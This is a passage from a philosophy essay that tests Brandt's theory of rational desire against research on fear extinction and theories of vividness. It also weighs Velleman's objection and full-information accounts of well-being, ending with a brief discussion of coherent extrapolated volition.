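Imagining the sounds reduced the later threat response as much as hearing them did. In both groups, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps suppress learned fear, acted as a hub. The fear persisted in the control group, according to CU Boulder's *Your brain on imagination*. It also reports Wager's advice that imagining the threat without its consequences may work better than imagining something nice. This advice fits Brandt's rule that the thought has to be about the thing itself.

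The experiment supports Brandt on a narrow point: imagining a cue can have the same kind of effect as encountering it. But the participants had only very recently learned to fear the sound, which meant nothing else to them. They were also just imagining the sound, not considering any facts about it. And with about 23 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference between imagining the sound and hearing it.

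The follow-up by Lyons and colleagues is less encouraging. They made their students afraid of two letters, had them imagine only one of them without shocks, and then showed them both again. If imagined extinction works, the students should have been less afraid of the letter they had imagined. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differed in the expected direction (p = 0.044). But the students' ratings of their own fear barely differed (p = 0.896), and the difference in skin conductance was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.359). The researchers treat the brain activity as a sign that extinction took place, but allow that imagined extinction may be weaker than the real kind and may need more trials. For Brandt, the ratings and skin conductance matter more than the brain activity, because he wanted to know whether the person would still feel the desire or aversion. The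 study had only 28 participants, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

Monzel and colleagues tested whether the mental picture contributes to the change. Reddan had noticed that brain activity varied more among people who imagined the sound than among people who heard it, and suggested that those with vivid imaginations might change more. Monzel's group recruited 30 people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will but can think about an object without one. They compared them with 44 ordinary controls and with 31 people who had to imagine while staring at a bright white screen, which is supposed to disrupt imagery. Everyone learned to expect a shock with one of two pictures, of a Christmas bauble and a banana box. An hour later they thought of each object ten times, without shocks.

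By the last few trials, none of the groups reacted more strongly to the threatening object than to the safe one, and the researchers found no difference between the groups in how the fear declined. The bright screen was a poor test, since the participants who saw it reported images about as vivid as the controls did. The people with aphantasia are better evidence, because they lacked the images by their own report and on a perceptual test but still unlearned the fear. They also reported less fear than the controls throughout the experiment, about 14 out of 100 compared with 30, although their skin responses were similar.

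This counts against the guess that vivid imagery raises k. If it did, people without imagery should have unlearned the fear more slowly. The images seem to have made the fear feel stronger without helping it to fade. Brandt could welcome this result in part, because people who can't picture anything could then use his procedure. But he would have to define vividness as something other than having clear images, or give up the idea that it makes reflection more effective.

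### Desires that come back

Extinguished responses often return. They can come back simply because time has passed, after an unexpected encounter with the old outcome, or in a different place from the one where they faded. Failing to predict this is one of the Rescorla–Wagner rule's errors. The rule implies that extinction erases what was learned in conditioning, so nothing remains that could return once V has fallen to zero.

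The psychologist Mark Bouton is known for his work on how place affects extinction. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone in one box, and the experimenter then extinguishes the fear in a second box with different walls and a different smell. When the rat goes back to the first box and hears the tone, it is afraid again. Bouton argues that extinction leaves the original learning largely intact and adds new learning, roughly that the tone is safe in the second box. Dunsmoor and Phelps discuss this kind of interference alongside the rival idea that extinction can sometimes erase the original memory.

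People show the same pattern. Keller (2022), in *Rewarded extinction increases amygdalar connectivity*, notes that relapse is common after treatment for anxiety, and that even in healthy adults, learned defensive responses tend to return in new situations. In the experiment by Monzel and colleagues, two unannounced shocks brought back some of the fear of the bauble or the banana box, although neither object was in sight at the time. The fear faded again over the next few minutes.

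These findings make the word "survive" in Brandt's definition hard to apply. Suppose the man has reflected every evening for a month and now plays with his daughter without reluctance. At Christmas he visits the flat where he grew up, someone suggests charades, and he feels as reluctant as he did before the month began. It is unclear whether his aversion has survived the reflection.

If a desire survives whenever some trace of it remains, then perhaps almost every learned desire survives, and hardly any are irrational. Brandt has a good reason to reject this reading. In a passage that Sennett quotes, Brandt equates having a valence at a given moment with being in a particular "central motive state" at that moment. A dormant association isn't a state of being moved by anything. On this definition, the man did lose his aversion and regained it at Christmas.

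But then whether he has the dislike depends on where he is and how long ago he last reflected, and the verdict could change with them. Brandt could deal with some of this by adding to the condition about appropriate times. The man would have to reflect in the old flat as well as at home, and the result would count only if it still held some months later. This seems a reasonable repair, and it fits the idea behind the asymptote, but it makes the procedure much longer and would not prevent every relapse. If a stranger bellowed at him in the street, his dislike of games might return, much as the fear of the bauble returned after the shocks, even though the stranger's temper is no evidence about games.

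Psychologists have tried to make extinction last by adding a reward. In *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*, 24 participants received money in connection with the kinds of picture that had earlier signalled a threat. Brandt excluded extrinsic rewards, so he couldn't pay the man to play charades. He could only have the man dwell on what is actually enjoyable about charades, and some people may find little to enjoy in the game.

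### How far Brandt depends on the learning theory

Sennett points out that drugs, behaviour modification and psychoanalysis can also change desires. A behaviourist could therefore say that desires are just conditioned responses and have little to do with facts, and someone who prescribes drugs could say that desires are states of neurons. A drug can also change a belief, but only by disrupting how people normally form and revise beliefs, so nobody concludes that beliefs are essentially chemical. Sennett sees no ready argument that reflection doesn't disrupt desires in the same way.

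Learning theory gives Brandt the beginnings of a reply to Sennett. If the man acquired his aversion through association and generalisation, it would ordinarily change through extinction and discrimination. These would have weakened it years ago if he hadn't kept away from games. Reflection would then give him, in concentrated form, the experience he missed. Piper would answer that this is still conditioning, not deliberation, and that Brandt has separated healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. Even so, it answers Sennett if people really do acquire their desires as Brandt supposed.

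Norman Daniels, in a passage that Sennett quotes, suggested that the classical learning theory behind Brandt's account "may be only a fragment of an adequate learning theory". He added in a note that Brandt had made little effort to connect it with recent cognitive psychology, especially research on development. Children pick up many of their desires by copying other people or listening to adults, and it isn't obvious that these desires consist of associations. Later research on fear gives Daniels some support. Lyons and colleagues mention studies of instructed extinction, in which people are told that the danger has passed, and vicarious extinction, in which people watch someone else encounter the feared cue without harm. Neither process relies on the person repeatedly encountering or imagining the cue.

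Brandt had partly prepared for this complaint. Near the start of his book, he wrote that he would state the psychological generalisations he relied on, and that even if they needed changing, he would have shown how to use a psychological theory for this purpose. His definition can still hold if the theory is wrong. If being told once is enough to remove some aversion, then that aversion reaches its asymptote after a single reflection, and the requirement to repeat does no harm. But he would lose his ability to predict the results. He could say in advance that the man's dislike of games would probably fade, because he had a theory of how the man acquired it. For a desire with some other history, such as a taste for solitude that a person has had since infancy, he would have to wait and see whether reflection changed it.

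## What vividness adds to believing a fact

Frank and Leo are brothers who have each smoked a packet a day since they were twenty. Both put the chance that smoking will kill them at about one in two, and both would bet at those odds. Frank states the figure as flatly as he would his postcode. Leo did too until one evening last winter, when he was struck by the thought that he might not live to see his daughter finish school. He learned nothing new that evening, and his estimate stayed at one in two.

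Piper gives a similar example in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. A twenty-year-old knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far off for her to worry about now. Sidgwick's champagne drinker thought of the next morning in the same way.

Brandt's test requires more than true beliefs, so he needs the difference between the brothers to be real and to matter. His definition of "ideally vivid" is partly circular and doesn't establish what that difference is.

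### Five things Leo might have that Frank lacks

A person can think about a fact without representing it vividly. A chest physician who smokes might spend the morning explaining survival rates to patients, then go outside for a cigarette while still thinking about them. Perhaps Frank just never thinks about the risk, and a belief that he isn't thinking about can hardly counter the smell of tobacco. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper describes Brandt's ideally rational person as "vividly and presently aware" of every relevant item, and "presently" would cover Frank's case. Attention probably helps to make a fact vivid. Sinhababu (2018), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, holds that attending to a thing makes one's representation of it more vivid, and that people use this to resist temptation by turning their attention from the temptation to their long-term goal.

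Vividness might instead be a matter of detail. Leo thought of the school hall and the seat where he would have sat, while Frank thinks only that smoking kills half of smokers. But the physician's thoughts are far more detailed than Leo's, down to the cell types and the drug doses. Kind, a philosopher of imagination, gives a neater counterexample in *Imaginative Vividness* (2017). Most people who imagine a tiger can't say how many stripes it has, but this question doesn't arise for an imagined black panther. The image of the panther is therefore more determinate, yet someone may well imagine the tiger more vividly. Perhaps only the relevant details count, just as people can learn more from an anatomical drawing than from a photograph because the artist has left things out. Kind doubts that anyone can say what makes a detail relevant without assuming what needs explaining. Her doubt is especially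 awkward for Brandt, since the obvious answer is that the relevant details are the ones that move the person.

Sensory imagery doesn't seem to explain the difference, although Leo also saw the hall in his mind's eye. In many countries cigarette packets carry photographs of diseased lungs, and Frank looks at one twenty times a day. No image he could form would be closer to seeing a diseased lung than the photograph is. Some facts also can't be pictured. Miyazono (2018), in *Vivid Representations and Their Effects*, recalls Descartes's example of a figure with a thousand sides, which people can understand as well as a triangle but can't picture in the same way. Similarly, Leo can picture an empty seat and himself in it, but he can't picture a one-in-two chance that the seat will be empty.

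Leo's fear may not explain the difference, because fear and understanding can each occur without the other. Frank might lie awake with a hangover, dreading the state of his lungs, and lose the dread by Monday lunchtime without having understood anything. A calmer man might fully understand the risk and throw away his cigarettes while feeling very little. Hume called such motives calm passions, and Sinhababu (2011) argues in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* that a calm passion can overpower a violent one, as happens when people act resolutely. Brandt also has his own reason not to define vividness by feeling. Fearing an outcome already involves being averse to it, and he wanted to leave open whether reflection would produce that aversion.

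The remaining possibility is that vividness might add acquaintance, which is knowing from experience what something is like. Suppose Leo once had pneumonia and knows what it is like to be short of air. If, as some philosophers think, only a person who has had an experience can fully know what it is like, Frank lacks a piece of knowledge. But people go back to smoking after heart attacks, even though they know what a heart attack is like. And at the back door Leo was thinking about being dead while his daughter sat her exams, not about breathlessness, and nobody knows from experience what being dead is like.

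### Whether vividness is one thing

All five features probably contribute something to vividness. Kind argues, however, that neither a single feature nor a mixture of them can explain it, at least for visual imagination.

Psychologists have been trying to measure the vividness of mental images since 1880, when Francis Galton asked 100 men to picture that morning's breakfast table and describe how bright, well-defined and naturally coloured the image was. David Marks's 1973 questionnaire, which is still widely used, has people picture familiar people and scenes and rate each image on a scale from no image at all to "perfectly clear and as vivid as normal vision". Because the scale itself uses the word "vivid", respondents have to decide what it means. Their scores correlate with their performance on some other tasks. Kind replies that this may show the questionnaire measures something useful,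 but gives no reason to think it measures vividness. Cornoldi and colleagues investigated what respondents based their ratings on and identified six features, including colour, richness of detail and how general the imagined object was, all of which made some difference.

Kind sets four conditions for a good definition of vividness. It must explain vividness by a feature that is well understood. That feature must apply to both perceiving and imagining, and it must mark a felt difference that typically holds between them. The difference must also be the one people mean when they talk about vividness.

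Clarity fails early. Kind's bedside clock looks blurred when she first wakes up, but her husband's face isn't blurred in that way when she imagines him while he is away, and she finds it hard to say in what sense it is unclear. Brightness fails too, because one can imagine a dim room as vividly as a sunny one. If vividness were intensity of colour, one could imagine the shower scene in *Psycho* only faintly, since the film is in black and white. Detail does well on the first three conditions but fails on the tiger and the panther. The mixture is the hardest to refute, mainly because nobody has said how much each ingredient counts or how much of it an image needs. Kind suspects that nobody could, and recommends that philosophers stop relying on the notion of vividness.

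Brandt could reply that she is discussing how visual imaginings feel, and that he never said vividness was visual. She also sets aside another use of the word that looks closer to his. Philosophers sometimes use "vivid" to distinguish absorbed imagining, such as people do when reading a novel, from merely supposing something for the sake of argument. They identify absorbed imagining by its effects, such as arousing emotion and prompting action. In these terms, Frank only supposes that he will die early.

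But Kind's warning about novels applies to Brandt too. Vividness can explain why novels move people more than philosophers' thought experiments do only if we can say what it consists in, apart from the fact that novels are more moving. Likewise, saying that Leo changed because the fact became vivid to him explains nothing unless we can say what that vividness was, apart from its effect on him.

Julia Langkau thinks the trouble comes from using "vivid" in two senses. According to Myers in *The Epistemic Role of Vividness*, she distinguishes mental images from imaginative experiences. A mental image is vivid to the extent that it accurately imitates perception, in clarity, detail, brightness, colour and perhaps other respects. An imaginative experience may contain images, but it also involves emotion and bodily feeling, and when people call one vivid they mean that it is intense. Imagining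 the shower scene can therefore be vivid even if the images have little colour.

This seems right about the word, and it fits the brothers. Frank has an excellent picture of a diseased lung in front of him but no intense experience. Leo's experience was intense, though perhaps with a rather sketchy picture of a school hall. Brandt wanted accuracy and force together, so that the fact itself would have the effect. If the two can be separated, an experience can be forceful but inaccurate. A good novelist might get Leo to feel his illness as an animal sitting on his chest, and Leo might never smoke again even though that image misrepresents his illness.

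### Vividness and knowledge

Myers leaves the nature of vividness open and asks what a person can learn from it. For example, someone might wonder whether a suitcase will fit in the boot of a car and imagine putting it in. A vivid imagining seems to be better evidence that the suitcase will fit than a faint one.

Myers argues that the vividness adds no such evidence. If vividness is a matter of how much the image represents, then extra detail about the suitcase's colour and texture may support beliefs about its colour and texture, but it gives no further reason to think that the suitcase will fit. If vividness is instead a matter of sheer intensity, it depends too much on things that have no bearing on the truth. Researchers have found that people form more vivid images while listening to music, and that they imagine pleasant things more vividly than unpleasant ones. (This second finding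 is unwelcome to Brandt, since most of the facts he wanted smokers to dwell on are unpleasant.)

According to Myers, vividness reflects how much information a person has stored about the thing imagined. In one experiment he cites, people imagined events more vividly when they set them at landmarks they had often visited. In another, people who knew more about birds formed more vivid images of them. A faint image is therefore a sign that the person may not know enough to rely on it. But even a vivid image may draw on information that is worthless as evidence, as when someone who has seen many science fiction films vividly imagines an alien invasion.

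On this view, the brothers may differ because Leo knows more about what a death from smoking involves, even though they agree about the odds. If Frank can form only a very hazy idea of life with lung disease, he should suspect that he knows little about it and put little trust in his own calm. This would be useful advice to anyone who tried Brandt's procedure. But it doesn't explain why Brandt's definition requires vividness, because the definition already requires all the available information. Once Frank has that information, the warning no longer applies. If he still feels nothing, Myers's account gives no reason to say that he has missed anything.

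Riley and Davies (2023), in *Vividness as the Similarity Between Generated Imagery and an Internal Model*, also connect vividness with what a person already believes, but they offer a theory of what vividness is. They first criticise Uku Tooming and Miyazono's theory that an image is vivid because the sensory information behind it is readily available in memory. Riley and Davies object that two people might have equally good access to the information but differ in how well they put it together. Availability would then help to produce vividness without being the same thing.

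In their own theory, a person's beliefs and expectations supply a model of how the imagined thing should look. The brain's attempt to produce an image of it is noisy, and the closer the image comes to the model, the more vivid it is. They give a formula for each property of an imagined object. In simplified notation, it is

V = s / A

Here s is how well the imagined property matches the person's nearest category, with 1 as a perfect match, and A is the size of that category. Suppose Frank tries to picture a smoker's lung, and the colour he imagines matches his category "dark" with s = 0.9. If "dark" takes up 0.3 of the range of colours he can distinguish, V is 3. If Leo's image matches "tar black" equally well, and "tar black" takes up only 0.05 of the range, V is 18. The vividness of the lung is a weighted average over colour, texture and other properties, and the vividness of the scene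 is a further average over objects.

The formula currently gives a precise colour a high score even if it is the wrong colour. Riley and Davies leave the comparison with the intended colour to a separate process of error correction. They have shown that their way of coding images can store and recover small pictures of handwritten digits, but they haven't yet compared the vividness formula with people's judgements.

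Their theory makes vividness relative to what the person believes. If Frank thinks that people with lung disease die in their sleep, his perfectly vivid image will be of a peaceful death. Brandt could accept this, because his procedure has the person believe the facts before dwelling on them. The theory would even give him a fairly clear meaning for "ideally vivid", namely that the image doesn't fall short of the person's beliefs in any respect. But the theory doesn't cover motivation, so Frank's image could be as vivid as possible and he could still finish his packet of cigarettes.

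### A smoker who cannot form images

The brothers have a sister, Ruth, who also smokes and has aphantasia. When asked to picture her son, she knows that she is thinking about him but sees no image.

If vividness requires images, it is hard to know how Brandt's test applies to Ruth. She can't reflect in an ideally vivid way, so there is no fact about what she, as she is, would want after doing so. One could ask what she would want if she could form images, but that question is about someone whose mind works differently, and Brandt wanted each verdict to depend on the psychology of the person who has the desire.

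There is also little reason to think Ruth needs the images, since the people with aphantasia in Monzel's experiment unlearned their fear without forming any. Myers cites several studies in which people who couldn't form vivid images did as well as others on tests of visual memory and mental rotation. If Ruth thinks one morning that her son will be nine when she dies, and throws her cigarettes away, she has plainly taken in the fact.

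Ruth's case therefore counts against any reading of Brandt on which "vivid" means pictorial. It also limits what Myers can conclude from a faint image, since Ruth's lack of images isn't evidence that she knows little about lung disease. Riley and Davies's theory can't measure how well she takes things in, because she has no image to compare with her model. Intense experience in Langkau's sense is a better candidate for what Brandt needed, because it can include emotion and bodily feeling, which Ruth has, as well as images.

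### How vividness might act on desire

Sinhababu gives the most direct account of what vividness does, a principle he calls Amplification by Vividness. As Miyazono states it, the effects of a desire increase in proportion to how vividly a person perceives or imagines the things they associate with its object. For example, gruesome pictures of a disease make people keener to get vaccinated against it, and people dread an injection more a moment before it than twenty years ahead.

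In one of Sinhababu's examples, a man who is trying to give up smoking stays out of smoky places because he knows what the smell will do to him. Even when he is asleep, it is true that he wants to quit more than he wants to smoke. Sinhababu calculates the force behind an action as

(baseline strength + amplification) × probability of getting what one wants

Suppose the man's baseline desires have a strength of 10 for quitting and 7 for smoking, and he is certain of getting whichever he chooses. He abstains. If the air in a bar then adds 4 to his desire to smoke, its effective strength becomes 11, and he lights a cigarette even though his baseline desire to quit is still stronger.

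Miyazono is sympathetic but wants to know what vividness is, since Sinhababu introduces it mostly by examples. One of several answers he tries comes from Hume's story about ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states, and the Athenians let only Aristides hear it. Aristides reported that the plan would be hugely advantageous and terribly unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it. Hume explained that "advantage" is too general an idea to have much hold on the imagination, which suggests that vividness has to do with how particular a representation is. Miyazono also mentions incentive salience, a neuroscience term for what turns a neutral signal into something an animal will work to get. Sinhababu replied that he liked the idea about particularity, as well as the idea that the most vivid imaginings are those most like sensation. He left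 a precise definition to future psychologists.

Miyazono also asks whether a desire can have stronger effects without being stronger. Many philosophers hold that a desire's strength is simply the size of its effects. Miyazono's own desire for good beer fades after three or four pints, and it seems natural to say that the desire has temporarily become weaker. Sinhababu answers that a desire has two levels of strength, a baseline and a final level that includes the effects of vividness. He says people need the final level to predict what someone will do and the baseline to judge what it would be rational to do.

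Even if this account is correct, it gives Brandt less than he needs, because amplification is temporary and doesn't change a desire's baseline strength. It could explain why Leo put out his cigarette that evening, but not why he would want one any less in the spring. For that, Brandt has to rely on whatever people learn from repeated reflection. On Sinhababu's view, the vividness of a temptation can also make someone act on it, but can't make the act any more rational. If so, one may wonder why vividness should have more authority when it comes from the facts against smoking than when it comes from the smoke.

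### Two ways to define vividness, and what each costs Brandt

Brandt could say that a fact is ideally vivid to someone when thinking about it has all the effect on their desires that it could have. This definition fits Leo, and also Ruth, who needs no images to meet it. But it makes the test very nearly circular, because vividness is supposed to explain why facts change desires and is now defined by that change. If Ruth had instead reflected for a year and still wanted to smoke, a critic could say that the facts had never become vivid to her, so her desire was still untested. A defender could appeal to Brandt's definition of relevance, which Piper already found circular in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, and say that facts which leave her desire alone are irrelevant to it, so her desire has passed the test. Nothing that happened during the year would settle which of them was right.

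Brandt can avoid this if he defines vividness by a fact's effects on everything except the desire being tested. Similarly, anaesthetists judge how deeply a patient is under from her breathing and pulse, before the surgeon makes the first cut. Leo has looked up what his life insurance pays, stopped talking about retiring to the coast, and started noticing when he coughs. These are signs that he has taken in the risk, and none of them is a change in how much he wants a cigarette. It is then an open question whether that desire will survive.

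The definition must also require that the effects be sensitive to the fact, because a man in a general panic might check his insurance and listen to his cough without having understood anything. If Leo learned that his risk was one in a thousand, most of the effects should go away. One weakness remains: the signs depend on what else a person cares about, so someone who cared about very little could take in the full risk and hardly show it. This is still probably the best definition available to Brandt, since it keeps what seemed right in the contrast between the brothers and doesn't depend on imagery.

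Alternatively, Brandt could define vividness without mentioning motivation, for instance as detail or as accuracy in imitating perception. This would avoid circularity, but he would then have to explain why surviving that kind of reflection should make a desire rational. If Frank gave up smoking after a month of looking at very detailed pictures with stirring music in the background, we could fairly ask what the detail and the music had to do with reasons. Piper's complaint in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt conflates conditioning with deliberation is strongest against this kind of definition.

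Sinhababu's examples suggest that vivid reflection corrects a bias toward what is near. Hume noticed that people imagine near things more vividly than distant ones, and Sinhababu applies this to a case of Christine Korsgaard's. Howard, a man in his thirties, needs a course of injections to live past fifty, but he refuses them because he has a horror of needles. He agrees that a long and happy life is the greater good, but his aversion to the needle is disproportionately strong because the needle is near and his sixties are far away. Sinhababu says that people like Howard end up worse off than they would have if they had considered everything equally vividly. On this view, vivid reflection removes the extra influence that the needle has only because it is near. Brandt argued similarly in 1963 that an experience's date gives it no quality that could make it more attractive.

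This is a good reason to require equal vividness, but it doesn't support the maximal vividness that Brandt asked for. If vividness doubled the strength of every desire, strengths of 10 and 7 would become 20 and 14, and the person would make the same choice. Sinhababu accepts that someone can act rationally after representing all the options dully. Brandt could answer that maximal vividness is the only level at which nothing can have an unfair advantage, but this assumes that a maximum exists, which David Velleman disputed.

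Probabilities are harder to deal with. A woman who pictures a plane crash as fully as she can will probably not want to fly, and knowing that the chance is less than one in a million doesn't make the picture less vivid. To weigh the safe flights properly, she would have to imagine a million uneventful landings just as fully. Brandt counted probabilities among the facts, so she would also have to reflect on the chance itself. But nobody can picture a chance, whether hers or Leo's one in two, and Brandt did not explain how reflection could give it the right weight.

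## Whether there is one fully vivid way to know all the facts

Marta wants a smaller nose, and she would want it even if nobody else ever noticed, so her desire is intrinsic. Suppose one patient in a hundred permanently loses the sense of smell after nose-reduction surgery. Brandt counted the likely effects of getting what one wants among the relevant facts, so this risk bears on whether her desire is rational.

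Marta could think about the figure alone until she has no doubt that the risk applies to her. She could watch a film of a nurse handing a jar of ground coffee to each of a hundred patients a month after their operations. Ninety-nine smile or nod, but one sniffs twice and looks up at the nurse, unable to smell it. Or she could listen to that patient describe her first year at home, when she drank sour milk without noticing and couldn't smell her baby's head.

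Suppose the figure leaves Marta's desire unchanged, the film strengthens it a little because it shows her many nice noses, and the story ends it. She gave each her full attention, and none misled her. Brandt's test depends on what she would want after ideally vivid reflection on the risk, and so far we have three different answers.

### One fact, many representations

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that Brandt's test assumes a uniquely vivid way of having the facts in mind, and that there is no such thing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

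1. Brandt's test asks what a person would want after representing the relevant facts to herself in an ideally vivid way.
2. Nobody can think about a fact except by representing it somehow, for example in words, numbers, pictures or a story.
3. Any fact has many accurate representations.
4. Two accurate representations of one fact can affect the same desire differently.
5. The demand for vividness doesn't select one of them, because each can be as vivid as its kind allows.
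6. So there may be no single answer to the question of what the person would want, and where there isn't, the test gives no verdict.

The first three steps are hard to deny. Someone might object to the fourth because the film and the story contain more facts than the figure does. Marta didn't know about the sour milk until she heard the story, so perhaps the story just gave her information that the figure left out. That is partly right, and Brandt would want her to know about the milk. But the way she thinks about the facts still makes a difference once she has them all. She can go over the patient's year as a list of symptoms, or she can remember the woman's voice. Even two figures can have different effects. "One in a hundred lose their sense of smell" and "ninety-nine in a hundred keep it" state the same risk, but a person may well feel more cheerful after reading the second.

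The fifth step is the crucial one. One film can be more vivid than another, but it is hard to say what would make the most vivid possible figure more or less vivid than the most vivid possible story. Brandt asked for full attention, maximal detail and no doubt. Marta could attend fully to the figure, the story or the film, and have no doubt about any of them. If detail decides which is most vivid, the film and the story beat the figure, but there is still no obvious way to rank the film against the story. If vividness means emotional intensity, the story probably wins, but then the test favours whichever representation is most upsetting.

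Defining vividness by a fact's effects on everything except the desire under test also doesn't help much. By that definition, Marta doesn't know the fact vividly if she reads the figure and does nothing about it. But if she would buy a gas alarm after either watching the film or hearing the story, the definition gives no reason to favor one over the other, even though she would still want the operation after the film and wouldn't after the story.

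### Three replies for Brandt

Brandt already required repeated reflection, so he could tell Marta to use every representation. But there is no end to the ways of telling a story, so she has to use some mixture. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a rough idea of what a mixture would do. Suppose her desire starts at 10, the figure supports a desire of 10 and the story supports a desire of 2, and each reflection moves her halfway to the level that the representation supports. If she alternates between them, her desire ends up swinging between about 7.3 after the figure and 4.7 after the story. It never settles, so it has no asymptote, which Brandt needed to decide the case. She could take the average, which is 6, but if she heard the story twice for every look at the figure, the average would be about 4.7.

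A natural way to choose the mixture is to match the odds. Marta would hear one story from a patient who lost her sense of smell and ninety-nine from patients who didn't. This would correct the worst unfairness in the example, where she listened only to the unlucky patient. But it doesn't settle how she should divide her time between stories and figures. Each patient could also give many true accounts of the year, and somebody would have to choose among them.

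Brandt could instead ask for the most accurate representation. This excludes some candidates, such as a film with a horror soundtrack or a story that its teller presents as typical, but it doesn't select one of the rest. A street map of London gets distances right, while the Underground map distorts them but makes it easier to see where to change trains, and neither is more accurate in general. Similarly, the figure gives the exact chance of the loss but not what the loss is like, while the story conveys what it is like but not the exact chance. Deciding which represents the risk more accurately requires deciding which aspect matters more to Marta's decision, and Brandt wanted to keep such judgements out of the procedure. Vividness can't settle the question either if Myers is right that it is evidence about how much a person knows, not about how the world is.

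If a defender said that only the story made Marta appreciate the risk, since only the story changed what she wanted, this would again define taking in a fact by the change it is supposed to explain. Sennett rejects a similar move. He imagines people who eat or drink compulsively even though they are fully aware of the harm, and he calls the suggestion that they don't really appreciate the facts speculation at best and "question-begging at worst".

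The remaining option is to accept that some desires have no definite verdict. A desire would be rational if it survived every accurate and fully vivid representation of the facts, irrational if it survived none of them, and undetermined otherwise. This seems to be Brandt's best reply. The word "bald" is useful although it doesn't classify every head, and a replacement for "good" might be useful in the same way. But Brandt would have to give up his aim of classifying every intrinsic desire as rational or irrational. He would also need undetermined desires to be fairly rare. If nearly every desire that people argue about were undetermined, like Marta's, the test would work only where nobody needed it. Velleman's argument doesn't show that undetermined desires are this common, because how often a desire survives some accurate representations but not others is an empirical question.

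### Knowing what a life is like

Marta's case involves only one fact, but many full-information theories require far more. In "Facts and Values" (1986), Railton wrote that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", with no errors of reasoning. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reconstructs how such theories come to require so much.

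Shemmer begins with the simple desire theory and adds full information about the thing desired, to deal with cases like the cherry pie. On a common view, which Shemmer doubts, the person must also know about the alternatives. Information is no use to someone who can't process it, so the theory adds the capacity to understand. In Shemmer's next example, a person choosing between two films could read everything about both and still not know how they would affect her, since only someone who experiences a film knows that. The theory therefore adds experience of the options and, finally, instrumental rationality. When the options are whole lives, the informed self must have experienced every life open to the actual person.

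By this stage the informed self may be a very different person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the pleasure of proving theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem is weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer. Railton avoids this difficulty by appealing to what the informed self would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's circumstances. But his theory still requires an informed self who has taken in all those lives. Sobel (1994) attacked this requirement in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calling the approach "unworkable", and Connie Rosati (1995) argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that the idea of the informed self is incoherent.

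The orphan who grew up in a monastery and could leave to become a cook shows the difficulty. To compare the two lives vividly, his informed self has to know what each is like from the inside. At the night service the monk believes that God is listening, and for him the cold and the early hour are part of the offering. A man who has spent ten years in kitchens and lost his faith will mostly notice, hearing the same psalms in the same chapel, that he is cold and tired. The informed self can't believe and not believe at once, so it can't know what the service is like for both men.

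Reviewing Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts such choices with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. A person's later tastes will be the same whichever flavour she picks. But someone choosing between becoming closely attuned to other people's feelings and staying stubbornly blind to them is deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. On Rosati's view, an informed self who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer either.

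Some experiences are incompatible with having full information. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker credits Sobel and Rosati with the point that someone who knows everything can't know what it is like to be surprised, and so doesn't know everything. Baker himself argues that an omniscient being would already know what it was going to do and so could not rationally deliberate about it. He thinks people assume too easily that every part of good deliberation can be perfect at the same time.

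These arguments assume that one can know what a life is like only by living it. This is plausible for simple sensations. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses the case of someone who would love the taste of pineapple, and no description seems to replace tasting it. The assumption is less plausible for whole lives. A man who has left a monastery remembers the night service, and a good novelist can give an unbeliever some idea of it. Norlin, who is fairly sympathetic to Rosati, says that Rosati doesn't really demonstrate that her informed self is impossible, and shows only that attempts to imagine it run into trouble. But Railton requires full and vivid information, which is more than "some idea", and Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the theory as Railton stated it.

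### Living the lives one after another

If nobody can occupy two outlooks at once, perhaps the informed self can occupy them in turn. In the simplest version, the orphan's informed self lives as a monk, then as a cook, then through every other life open to him, remembering everything. But he lives only the first life as the orphan would live it, because he brings his memories to each later one. If he is a monk first, he may spend his years in the kitchen missing the silence, and if he is a cook first, he may never manage the monk's faith. By the fortieth life, he can't be innocent or even very curious. What he knows of each life would then depend on the order in which he lived them, and it is hard to see what would make one order correct.

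Sobel thought the most plausible version was one with forgetting. The informed self lives one life, loses all memory of it, lives the next one fresh, and recovers all the memories at the end. This stops earlier lives from influencing later ones, but Sobel argued that the problem returns when the memories do. The informed self then has a single outlook, shaped by all the lives together, and its memory of the night service may be nothing like the service was. He also suspected that the process might drive the informed self mad.

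Even a sane informed self might judge badly. After experiencing the best of the available lives, it might see the orphan's actual life as people see their own after an accident has severely damaged their minds. It might then conclude that he would be better off dead. Sobel worries that it would reach this verdict because of the contrast with the better lives, however good the orphan's life was in itself.

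In a post on the forum LessWrong about coherent extrapolated volition, crazy88 and a co-author suggest a way to avoid any forgetting. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Inspired by Nick Bostrom, crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and letting some of them form a parliament that votes and makes trades. The monk and the cook would each have a seat, so no single version of the person would have to be both.

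The post concedes that no member of this parliament could compare its own life with all the others, and that the result would depend on which members had seats. If most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane, a randomly selected parliament might consist mostly of insane members. The post suggests that these faults may be tolerable in a method for estimating what someone values, but perhaps fatal in a definition of it. Brandt was offering a definition, although a reforming one, so he can't simply use the parliament.

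A more modest arrangement would have each version of the orphan write a report for the orphan to read with his ordinary outlook. This avoids the forgetting and the voting. But a report is a representation, so Velleman's problem arises again. The monk could describe his life in a timetable or a poem, and the two might affect the orphan quite differently.

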